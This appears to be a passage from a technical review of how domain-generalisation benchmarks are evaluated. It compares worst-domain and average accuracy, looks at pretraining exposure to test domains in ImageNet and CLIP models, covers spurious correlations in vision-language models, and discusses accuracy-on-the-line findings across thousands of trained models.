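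The largest part of the error differed between the two datasets that Galstyan and colleagues studied. In their own version of coloured digits, each digit class has a different random colour in each domain. The features separated the classes well within an unseen domain, but most networks misclassified over 80% of its digits, so the error lay in the last two parts. Adding a penalty that made the features independent of the domain reduced the error to 9%, but only when the penalty had the right strength.

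On Camelyon17, poor separation of the classes at the unseen hospital accounted for the largest part of the better models' error. Making the features more alike across hospitals did not help. Even ordinary ERM training made them more alike, while they became less useful at new hospitals.

Galstyan and colleagues tried ERM on fixed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The error fell from 28.7% to 7.7% at one unseen hospital and from 16.4% to 13.8% at the other, so the second hospital now had the higher error. In this case, which domain was worst depended on the features, not just the images.

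Researchers could calculate the same four parts for a benchmark's worst domain. A large fourth part would mean that the information needed was available but the classifier relied on something else, such as a spurious correlation. A large second part is harder to interpret, because the images may be difficult or the network may have discarded useful features during training when a shortcut made them unnecessary. The calculation requires labelled test data, and Galstyan and colleagues assume that class frequencies are the same in all domains, which excludes Terra Incognita.

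### The case for the average

Average accuracy is more stable than worst-domain accuracy. In DomainBed, the standard error of the average for a typical algorithm is about 0.6 points on PACS and 0.4 on VLCS, while the standard error of worst-domain accuracy is about 1.1 points on PACS and 0.9 on VLCS. Measuring worst-domain accuracy on PACS as precisely as the average would take about four times as many repetitions, or about 950 trained models per algorithm instead of 240.

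Worst-domain accuracy is noisier than the average across domains, but it also varies more between algorithms, which partly offsets the noise. On PACS, its range is 6.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the average. Relative to the standard error, the average still separates the algorithms slightly better on both datasets.

Average accuracy uses the results from every domain. Three quarters of the models that a researcher trains for PACS have no effect on worst-domain accuracy, except to establish that they did better. Mixup's ten-point gain at one Terra Incognita camera does not change the minimum, but it would benefit an ecologist with many cameras, some of them like that one.

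For a user who expects new domains to resemble the benchmark's in kind and proportion, the average over held-out domains estimates their likely accuracy. The minimum measures accuracy only on the hardest domain, which on VLCS is LabelMe for every algorithm.

The argument is weakest when a few domains differ greatly from the rest and failing on them would have serious consequences. In ColoredMNIST, for example, the averages are stable and don't show that accuracy collapses in the reversed domain.

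## Tests of whether pretrained models have already seen the test domains

Almost every method compared so far starts from a network pretrained on a large image collection. DomainBed uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whose 1.3 million training images are mostly photographs. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. If a researcher holds out the photos in PACS, an ImageNet network has still trained on many photos, and CLIP has probably trained on sketches and cartoons as well.

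Exposure to the test domains during pretraining affects both average and worst-domain accuracy. A model can score well on familiar domains, and so raise its average, without having generalised from the training domains. Its lowest score may be on the domain that pretraining covered least, which is not necessarily one where a spurious correlation fails.

### What ImageNet contributes to each domain

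Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of training the same pretrained ResNet-50 on the training domains. They either trained only the last layer, which left the ImageNet features unchanged, or fine-tuned the whole network. Full fine-tuning makes more use of the training domains and would normally give higher accuracy. If it doesn't, most of the accuracy on the held-out domain probably comes from pretraining. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method that learns from images without labels.

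| Held-out domain | Supervised, last layer only | Supervised, whole network | Self-supervised, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS photos | 97.7 | 97.4 | 95.4 |
| PACS paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| PACS cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 | 79.5 |
| PACS sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Office-Home art | 64.0 | 61.1 | 49.6 |
| Office-Home clip art | 50.3 | 51.1 | 45.2 |
| Office-Home real-world photos | 79.7 | 75.7 | 68.6 |
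| DomainNet real photos | 61.9 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 3.4 | 12.6 | 12.9 |

Training only the last layer was at least as good on all three photo domains in the table, and far worse on sketches and quick drawings. It tended to do best on the domains whose image feature statistics were closest to ImageNet's. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports 95.0% for its own method, 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM on the held-out PACS photos with a fine-tuned ResNet-18, so the choice of algorithm hardly mattered.

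The last two columns suggest how much ImageNet's labels help. On PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the hardest domain benefits least or not at all. For example, replacing supervised with self-supervised pretraining lowers accuracy by 2.0 points on PACS photos but only 0.4 on sketches. Worst-domain accuracy is therefore less inflated than average accuracy on these datasets. On VLCS and NICO++, which consist entirely of photographs, the hardest domain loses the most, with drops of 2.0 points on LabelMe and 5.7 on water. Many of these differences are within the reported errors.

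Yu and colleagues recommend that researchers compare algorithms on networks with self-supervised pretraining or no pretraining. With self-supervised networks, training only the last layer no longer beat full fine-tuning. This suggests that less information about the labels leaks into the test, although these networks were still pretrained on the photos.

Training from scratch avoids exposing a model to the test domains during pretraining, but only DomainNet and NICO++ have enough images for it. Yu and colleagues ranked ten algorithms when trained from scratch and under each kind of pretraining. The from-scratch ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking under supervised pretraining, and 0.58 and 0.60 with the rankings for two self-supervised networks. With only ten algorithms, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be chance, so these results only weakly support their recommendation.

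On their new leaderboards, RSC rose from seventh to second, while Fishr, which aligns the training domains' gradients, fell from third to sixth or eighth, depending on the leaderboard. The new leaderboards also use a different number of test domains for two of the five datasets, so pretraining may not explain all of the changes in rank. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, ranked first on every leaderboard.

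These rankings all use average accuracy, but SWAD ranks lower on VLCS by worst-domain accuracy. With MoCo-v2 pretraining, it had the second-highest average of the ten algorithms (77.7%) and the lowest worst-domain accuracy (61.9%). ERM had an average of 76.9% and a worst-domain accuracy of 64.3%. The two measures can therefore disagree even when pretraining uses no labels.

### Testing one model on several unseen domains

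Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains, and they measured how far this limits the benefit of tuning on test data. They divided the six domains of NICO++ into two halves, trained on one half and tested on the other. When the test domains were autumn, rock and dim light, oracle selection raised the average by 0.49 points if they could choose different hyperparameters for each domain, but by only 0.10 points if they had to use the same ones for all three.

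When researchers test one model on several unseen domains, the lowest score describes that model rather than the training method, but it also depends on which domains they hold out together. In their DomainNet leaderboards, Yu and colleagues hold out quick drawings with paintings, so sketches remain in the training data. Holding out quick drawings with sketches instead would remove the most similar domain from training and probably lower the minimum, even with the same algorithm. Papers that report a minimum under this protocol therefore need to state the grouping.

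A single choice of hyperparameters can also favour the easier domains. When Yu and colleagues chose the settings with the best results over three test domains, instead of using training-domain validation, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 71.4% in dim light and from 11.1% to 10.8% on quick drawings. These differences are small, but they show that even tuning on test data does not necessarily raise worst-domain accuracy if the target is overall accuracy.

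### Training CLIP without drawings

Removing a domain from the pretraining data gives more direct evidence. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, did this for what they call renditions, such as paintings, sketches and clip art. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200 million.

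They labelled 19,000 of these images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, according to whether fine texture was preserved. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the images selected from validation data were classified correctly. This produced a training set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because at least 5% of the images in several DomainNet domains were of the wrong kind.

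They trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of equal size. The table gives average accuracies on the cleaned test sets.

| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so it wasn't generally worse. Replacing some of the natural images with renditions restored the lost accuracy (middle row), which strengthens the case that the missing renditions caused the drop.

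Earlier work removed the images most similar to the test sets from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, which seemed to show real generalisation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as sketches, so a model could learn what sketches look like without having seen a copy of any test sketch.

The models were smaller than those now used on DomainBed, and PACS was not among the test sets. However, the relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a similar loss with larger ones. Some of what the models learned from natural images carried over to renditions, since models that had seen more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

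A high worst-domain score for a CLIP model on PACS has at least two explanations. The method may generalise from photos, cartoons and paintings to sketches, or CLIP may have learned to recognise sketches during pretraining. A reference model that had never seen sketches could distinguish these explanations, but benchmark researchers rarely have the means to train one.

### Images that CLIP already matches to their labels

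CLIP turns both images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a picture without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification, it picks the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the most similar embedding. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used this similarity to measure how well pretraining had prepared a model for each test image. For an image *I* and a text *T* with the correct label, the alignment score is

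$$\frac{\langle f_I(I),\,f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders before fine-tuning. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. Having similar pictures in the pretraining data was evidently not enough, and the model also had to have learned to connect them with the right words.

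Images scoring at least 0.21 were called aligned, and those scoring lower were called misaligned. Images were discarded if they scored below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, or above 0.4, where the picture often contained text naming the object. The reference model in the table was trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain. CLIPood fine-tunes CLIP while keeping it close to the original model.

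| Dataset | ERM, aligned | ERM, misaligned | CLIPood, aligned | CLIPood, misaligned | Reference, aligned | Reference, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.1 | 76.9 | 97.7 | 87.2 | 97.8 | 92.9 |
| VLCS | 85.3 | 76.4 | 92.5 | 80.7 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
| Office-Home | 78.1 | 42.9 | 90.9 | 63.9 | 88.5 | 61.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.0 | 16.5 | 63.5 | 19.9 | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| DomainNet | 63.1 | 22.3 | 78.9 | 33.9 | 81.6 | 48.8 |
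| Average | 71.1 | 47.0 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on misaligned images. The reference model's accuracy also falls by 15.2 points, so roughly half of the drop occurs even without an unseen domain. Many of these images are simply hard to classify. Outside Terra Incognita, images with low scores tended to show small objects, such as a car in front of a historic building.

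On misaligned Office-Home images, CLIPood does slightly better than the reference model, so an unseen domain can't be the main difficulty there. On misaligned Terra Incognita images, it scores 19.9%, while the reference model reaches 83.2%. These images contain enough information to identify the animals, but models trained on images from other cameras don't learn to use it. The mix of species also differs between the aligned and misaligned images, so particular species may account for part of the problem.

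Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones, but their zero-shot results suggest a milder conclusion. Before fine-tuning, CLIP averaged 79.0% on aligned images and 48.1% on misaligned ones. Fine-tuning with CLIPood raised these averages by 5.7 and 9.0 points, so it helped more where pretraining was weak, although a large gap remained between the two groups.

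Accuracy on misaligned images is a kind of worst-group score, and it reveals a weakness that doesn't show up in an average over domains. It can't replace worst-domain accuracy, because the groups depend on the pretrained model. A researcher who starts from a different version of CLIP has to divide the images again, and the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

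*SHED* (Gan and Wei, 2026) reports results on the five photographic and drawn datasets in DomainBed. Its method fine-tunes CLIP after subtracting each domain's average embedding, which is meant to remove the domain's style. The table compares this method with CLIP without fine-tuning, both using ViT-B/16, a medium-sized network. The minima come from the paper's scores for each domain.

| Dataset | CLIP zero-shot, average | CLIP zero-shot, minimum | SHED, average | SHED, minimum | SHED's hardest domain |
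|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.2 | 88.3 | 97.6 | 91.9 | Sketches |
| VLCS | 81.7 | 65.5 | 85.4 | 68.3 | LabelMe |
| Office-Home | 82.4 | 68.0 | 87.7 | 75.0 | Clip art |
| Terra Incognita | 33.4 | 23.4 | 62.5 | 48.4 | Camera L46 |
| DomainNet | 57.5 | 14.2 | 63.9 | 21.0 | Quick drawings |

SHED has the highest average over the five datasets in the paper's comparison. On Terra Incognita, a 2025 method that trains with varied text prompts scored slightly higher, at 63.3%.

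Models have little room left to improve on PACS. SHED scores 100.0% on photos, 99.6% on cartoons and 98.9% on paintings, so sketches account for more than four fifths of its remaining error. In *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 98.5% for a larger CLIP model without any training on PACS.

When three of four domains are almost solved, the average and the minimum give nearly the same information. Gan and Wei give PACS scores by domain for five methods, and both measures rank them in the same order. The two rankings can still differ when averages are very close. Chen and colleagues compare their own method, which adjusts CLIP's text prompt to each test image, with the earlier PromptStyler. Their method has the higher average (97.3% against 97.2%), but PromptStyler does better on sketches, the worst domain for both (92.3% against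 91.5%).

VLCS also has less room for improvement than its average suggests. SHED's average is 7.9 points above ERM's in DomainBed, but its accuracy on LabelMe is only 4.0 points higher. Wrong labels may be part of the reason. Teterwak and colleagues' filter for them removed 12.4% of VLCS, the largest share of any dataset. Their reference model scored above 92% on both parts of the remaining data but 87.9% on the full dataset, so the discarded images caused many of its errors. Chen and colleagues found that a larger CLIP model did no better, scoring 82.4% compared with 82.8% for the medium-sized one.

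VLCS scores are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues changed the medium-sized model's prompt from "a photo of a" to "a random style of a", each followed by the class name, its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 70.3%. The prompt is another hyperparameter for zero-shot models, and a researcher who picks it after seeing the benchmark results is using oracle selection.

Terra Incognita has the most room for improvement. SHED's average is about 30 points below the 92.4% that Teterwak and colleagues' reference model achieved, although the two used different versions of CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP scores only 33.4%, so pretraining alone does not solve the benchmark. DomainNet is in between. Its average of 63.9% is only 6.5 points below the reference model's, but accuracy on quick drawings is just 21.0%.

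Recent papers rarely state the worst-domain accuracy for these datasets. Gan and Wei give a score for each domain and an average, as do the PACS tables in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026). Chen and colleagues give per-domain scores only for PACS, so readers can't find the worst-domain accuracy for their other three datasets.

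*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports only averages, although it warns that comparing algorithms by average alone can be misleading. In the same passage, it repeats Eastwood and colleagues' reason for reporting only averages, which is that these datasets have too few domains.

The practice differs in at least one neighbouring field, fake-news detection. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) treats topics such as health and politics as domains and reports the lowest accuracy beside the average. Two of its methods have nearly equal averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their lowest scores are 86.96% and 89.66%.

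### Spurious correlations in large vision-language models

The benchmarks described so far test classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Large vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, answer free-form questions about images, and for most of them, only the company that built the model can check the training data. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started with a model's mistakes and looked for spurious correlations that could explain them.

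GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then judged that a spurious correlation could explain 1,717 of the errors, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

To test each explanation, they used an image generator to make ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a case only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cases, each with the original question and one question for each of the ten generated pictures with the feature, making 1,364 questions.

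The table shows four of the 15 models they tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same source benchmarks.

| Model | Original misleading questions | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

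All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original questions, partly because every question was one that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. That guaranteed GPT-4o a low score, and other models may share its weaknesses. The generated pictures are a fairer test, but the best model still scored only 51.5% on them. The ordinary questions aren't matched to the misleading ones, so the gap in scores between them also reflects differences in difficulty. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores are weak evidence about later models.

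Asking the models to reason step by step helped only a little on the original questions. Warning them about misleading features helped more, raising GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9% in a separate run.

Fine-tuning had the largest effect. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-VL 7B on some of the generated pictures and tested it on types of spurious correlation it had not trained on. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest the model learned a general habit of looking at the whole scene. It may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was always wrong in the training examples but is usually right elsewhere.

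This fine-tuning would lower the average accuracy over the source benchmarks by almost the full 14 points, because reviewers had attributed only 194 of the 55,911 source questions to spurious correlations. But it would raise the lower of the model's two accuracies, on misleading and ordinary questions, from 35.2% to 67.2%. Adding ordinary questions to the training data gave a compromise, with 64.8% accuracy on the misleading questions and 74.5% on the ordinary ones.

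## Correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across many models

Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned model improved on misleading questions but got worse on ordinary ones. To find out how common such trade-offs are, researchers train hundreds or thousands of models and compare each one's in-distribution accuracy with its out-of-distribution accuracy. Large studies have mostly found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern that researchers call accuracy on the line. If spurious correlations often misled models in new domains, we should see the opposite, because the models that use them most would do well in-distribution and badly elsewhere.

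### Thousands of models on one plot

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, follow three steps:

1. Train many models on the same data source, varying the type of model, the hyperparameters, the amount of data and the random seed.
2. Test every model on new data from that source and on data from a different one.
3. Draw each model as a point, with one accuracy on each axis.

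The in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies are converted to a probit scale before being plotted. The probit of an accuracy *a* is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1%, 2 for 97.7% and 3 for 99.9%, so the scale stretches the region near 100%, where models have only a point or two left to gain. The points lie closer to a straight line on this scale.

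If each model is plotted as a point by its in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, the Pearson correlation *r* measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It is 1 if all points fall on a rising line and −1 if they fall on a falling one. Its square, *R²*, is the share of the variation in one accuracy that a straight line fitted to the points explains.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. CIFAR-10, listed in the table, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

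| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | Models | *R²* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected imitation | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

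Out-of-distribution accuracy was usually lower than in-distribution accuracy, but in-distribution accuracy predicted it almost exactly. On CIFAR-10, longer training, more data or different hyperparameters changed both accuracies along the same linear trend.

The FMoW result matters for the choice between reporting average and worst-domain accuracy, because the benchmark's official score is accuracy in the worst region. The models' ranking by worst-region accuracy could have been predicted from their in-distribution accuracies with few mistakes. Users could still learn from the worst-region score how poorly a model would do in that region.

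The correlation was weak under some shifts. On Camelyon17, models with an in-distribution accuracy of 95% scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the unseen hospital. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the variation. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 test images, *R²* was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

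They suggest that papers on robustness report both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy and show whether a new method lies above the line that ERM models form. A method on the line does no better out of distribution than an ERM model with the same in-distribution accuracy. The same check would be useful for worst-domain accuracy, since a better network can raise it without relying any less on shortcuts.

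### Why the points might form a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of the pattern. Two classes form round clouds of points in *d* dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. In the new domain, the centres move to ±(αμ + βΔ) and the spread becomes γσ, where Δ is a random direction. For a linear classifier that does not depend on Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}} .$$

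The right-hand side shrinks as *d* grows, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses. Accuracy in the new domain then depends only on accuracy in the old one. If α/γ is 0.7, for example, a model with 84.1% accuracy in the old domain gets about 75.8% in the new one, and a model with 97.7% gets about 91.9%.

The result depends on the shift being unrelated to what the models learned. Miller and colleagues note that the linear trend can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A reversed spurious correlation is closer to that case than to a random shift. In ColoredMNIST, models are rewarded in training for using colour, and the correlation between colour and label reverses in the −90% domain.

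### What others inferred from the line

Miller and colleagues write that not all shifts produce linear trends and that researchers should not work only on in-distribution accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues went further in a large 2022 study. They reported no trade-off in which more accurate models overfit to spurious features, and advised practitioners who want robustness to focus on in-distribution error. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers have often read accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice.

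That inference goes beyond what a correlation can show. Suppose every model in a plot classifies 20% of the images by colour and the rest by shape. Colour gives the right label 85% of the time in the training domains and 50% in the new one. The models differ only in how accurately they classify by shape, from 55% to 75%. The weakest model scores 61% in-distribution and 54% in the new domain, and the strongest scores 77% and 70%. Every model loses seven percentage points under the shift because it relies on colour, yet the plot shows a perfect rising line. The loss appears as the line's distance below the diagonal, where both accuracies would be equal. Harder images could also produce that distance, so the plot does not identify the cause.

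The line would slope downward only if differences in how much the models use colour outweighed differences in their general skill. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on which models a researcher trains.

### Inverse correlations on real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises because the models they compared were too similar. They tested this on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, starting from ten networks that the WILDS team had trained with different random seeds. They kept each network's features fixed and retrained only the last layer, using every combination of ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ERM models.

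They then repeated the retraining with a method that makes models differ from one another. It trains 24 classifiers at once on the same features *h* and adds a penalty to their classification loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}}=\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h),$$

where $g_i$ is the output of classifier *i*. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ shows which features would change that classifier's answer. The penalty is high when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so training pushes them towards different ones.

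Among the ERM models, further training usually raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the unseen hospital. This pattern was obvious among the more varied models. In some plots, accuracy at the unseen hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a peak and then fell. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ERM models with ten passes, combining all ten networks in one plot, the points formed a vertical band instead of falling lines.

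Wenzel and colleagues had seen such a band on other data. Their plots showed four patterns, to which Teney and colleagues add a fifth.

| Pattern across models | Pair of domains in Wenzel and colleagues' study | Interpretation by Teney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | DomainNet clip art and sketches | Mild shift |
| Vertical line | PACS sketches and photos | The training data do not settle which features to use |
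| Flat line at low accuracy | DomainNet infographics and quick drawings | Shift too severe for learning to transfer |
| No clear trend | Terra Incognita cameras L46 and L38 | As for the vertical line, but with more varied in-distribution accuracy |
| Falling line | None | Higher in-distribution accuracy conflicts with the goal |

Teney and colleagues explain the fifth pattern by proving that, in a simple linear model, adding one spurious feature can lower the in-distribution loss and raise the out-of-distribution loss.

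They trained standard networks on five more datasets, using ERM and four common variations, and recorded in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy after every pass through the data. They found inverse correlations of varying strength between the two on four of the five datasets. On Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers whose topics change over time, the two accuracies peaked at different stages of training.

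These further experiments are more persuasive because they use training methods that people actually use. The Camelyon17 models, by contrast, are linear classifiers on fixed features, and the clearest examples come from a penalty designed to produce unusual models. Teney and colleagues concede that they cannot estimate how often inverse correlations occur.

Their argument also affects how to read algorithm comparisons. Training-domain validation discards every model with lower in-distribution accuracy, so a study that uses it can never show that one of those models would have done better out of distribution. They criticise Lynch and colleagues for reporting no correlation on Spawrious, where every method had an in-distribution accuracy of 98% to 99%, a range too narrow for any pattern to appear.

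Label errors in the training data can also make the correlation negative. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a variant of ColoredMNIST and tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. For the same shift, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but the correlation became negative with more label noise. It stayed positive if training stopped before the networks memorised the wrong labels.

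### When a benchmark can reveal a spurious correlation

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, judge benchmarks by whether their shifts penalise models for using shortcuts. Without that penalty, good results reveal little about whether a model uses them. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still generalises well, and well-specified if it contains a shift that would expose reliance on the spurious correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for such a shift and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

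A workshop paper from the year before, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition. In the new domain, the spurious correlation must either reverse or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio.

The coloured digits show what "sufficiently" means. Suppose shape gives the right label 75% of the time everywhere, and colour does so 85% of the time in the training domains. A model follows colour for a share *c* of the images and shape for the others. If colour is right for *q*% of the images in the new domain, the two accuracies are

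$$\text{in-distribution}=75+10c,\qquad \text{new domain}=75+(q-75)\,c .$$

| Domain | Shape only (*c* = 0) | Half and half (*c* = 0.5) | Colour only (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains (colour right 85%) | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| New domain, colour right 80% | 75 | 77.5 | 80 |
| New domain, colour right 50% | 75 | 62.5 | 50 |
| New domain, colour right 10% | 75 | 42.5 | 10 |

At 80%, the correlation between colour and label is weaker, but colour still predicts the label better than shape does. The model that relies entirely on colour therefore has the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution, and the points form a rising line. The line slopes downward only when *q* is below 75, where a model would do better without colour. This can happen without the correlation between colour and label reversing, since colour is already useless at 50%.

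Reporting the minimum does not repair a misspecified benchmark, because a model that relies on colour can have the highest minimum too.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line. By their criterion, these datasets cannot test robustness to spurious correlations. For example, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later measured a correlation across models of 0.81 on PACS with sketches held out and 0.89 on Terra Incognita with camera L46 held out. ColoredMNIST does not show accuracy on the line when the −90% domain is held out, as the last row of the table shows. Neither does Waterbirds when researchers report worst-group accuracy, because the rare groups reverse the link between bird and background.

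The linear fits for PACS and Terra Incognita are weaker than most of those in *Accuracy on the Line*. A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to an *R²* of 0.66. The rank correlations are 0.67 and 0.60. A group of very weak models can produce a high Pearson correlation even if in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are barely related among the better models. In-distribution accuracy therefore leaves a good deal of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy unexplained on these two datasets, and whether they count as "on the line" depends partly on the threshold chosen.

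A benchmark can lack accuracy on the line and still be poorly specified. Wenzel and colleagues found no positive correlation between accuracy on infographics and accuracy on quick drawings, where nothing the models learned carried over. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line, but developers who follow this advice still have to check that a good model could succeed on them. Training a reference model on the test domain would help.

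Some independent support comes from research on predicting a model's accuracy in a new domain from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current prediction methods fail when the test groups combine a label with a strongly correlated attribute. Five of the methods worked much better on single classes of PACS, which have no such built-in correlation. Their average rank correlation with the true accuracies was between 0.64 and 0.79 for each class.

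For new benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which could change how a symptom relates to a diagnosis without anyone designing the shift. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers also found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, a collection of online comments, so the problem extends beyond images.

### Searching for images on which better models do worse

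A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many images for which the relation is reversed. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) provides an early example, CIFAR-10-NEG, a set of images on which classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to search for such images in domain-generalisation benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with more than 35 architectures. They recorded $z_{ij}=1$ if model *i* classified image *j* of the held-out domain correctly and $z_{ij}=0$ if it did not. If $s_j$ is 1 for selected images and 0 for the rest, model *i*'s accuracy on a selection of *S* images is

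$$a_i(s)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_j s_j\,z_{ij}.$$

The method looks for the selection of size *S* with the lowest correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracies and $a_i(s)$, both on the probit scale. Trying every selection is impossible, so it lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$r\big(a^{\text{ID}},a(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

by gradient descent. The second term keeps the selection close to the chosen size. The researchers used 60% of the models to make the selection, 20% to tune the search and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation.

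The table gives the largest subsets they list with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The correlations come from their detailed results.

| Held-out domain | Models | Correlation on all data | Largest negative subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
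| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, camera L46 | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

A smaller selection at camera L46, with 1,000 of its 6,122 images, has a correlation of −0.77. Its rank correlation is only −0.22.

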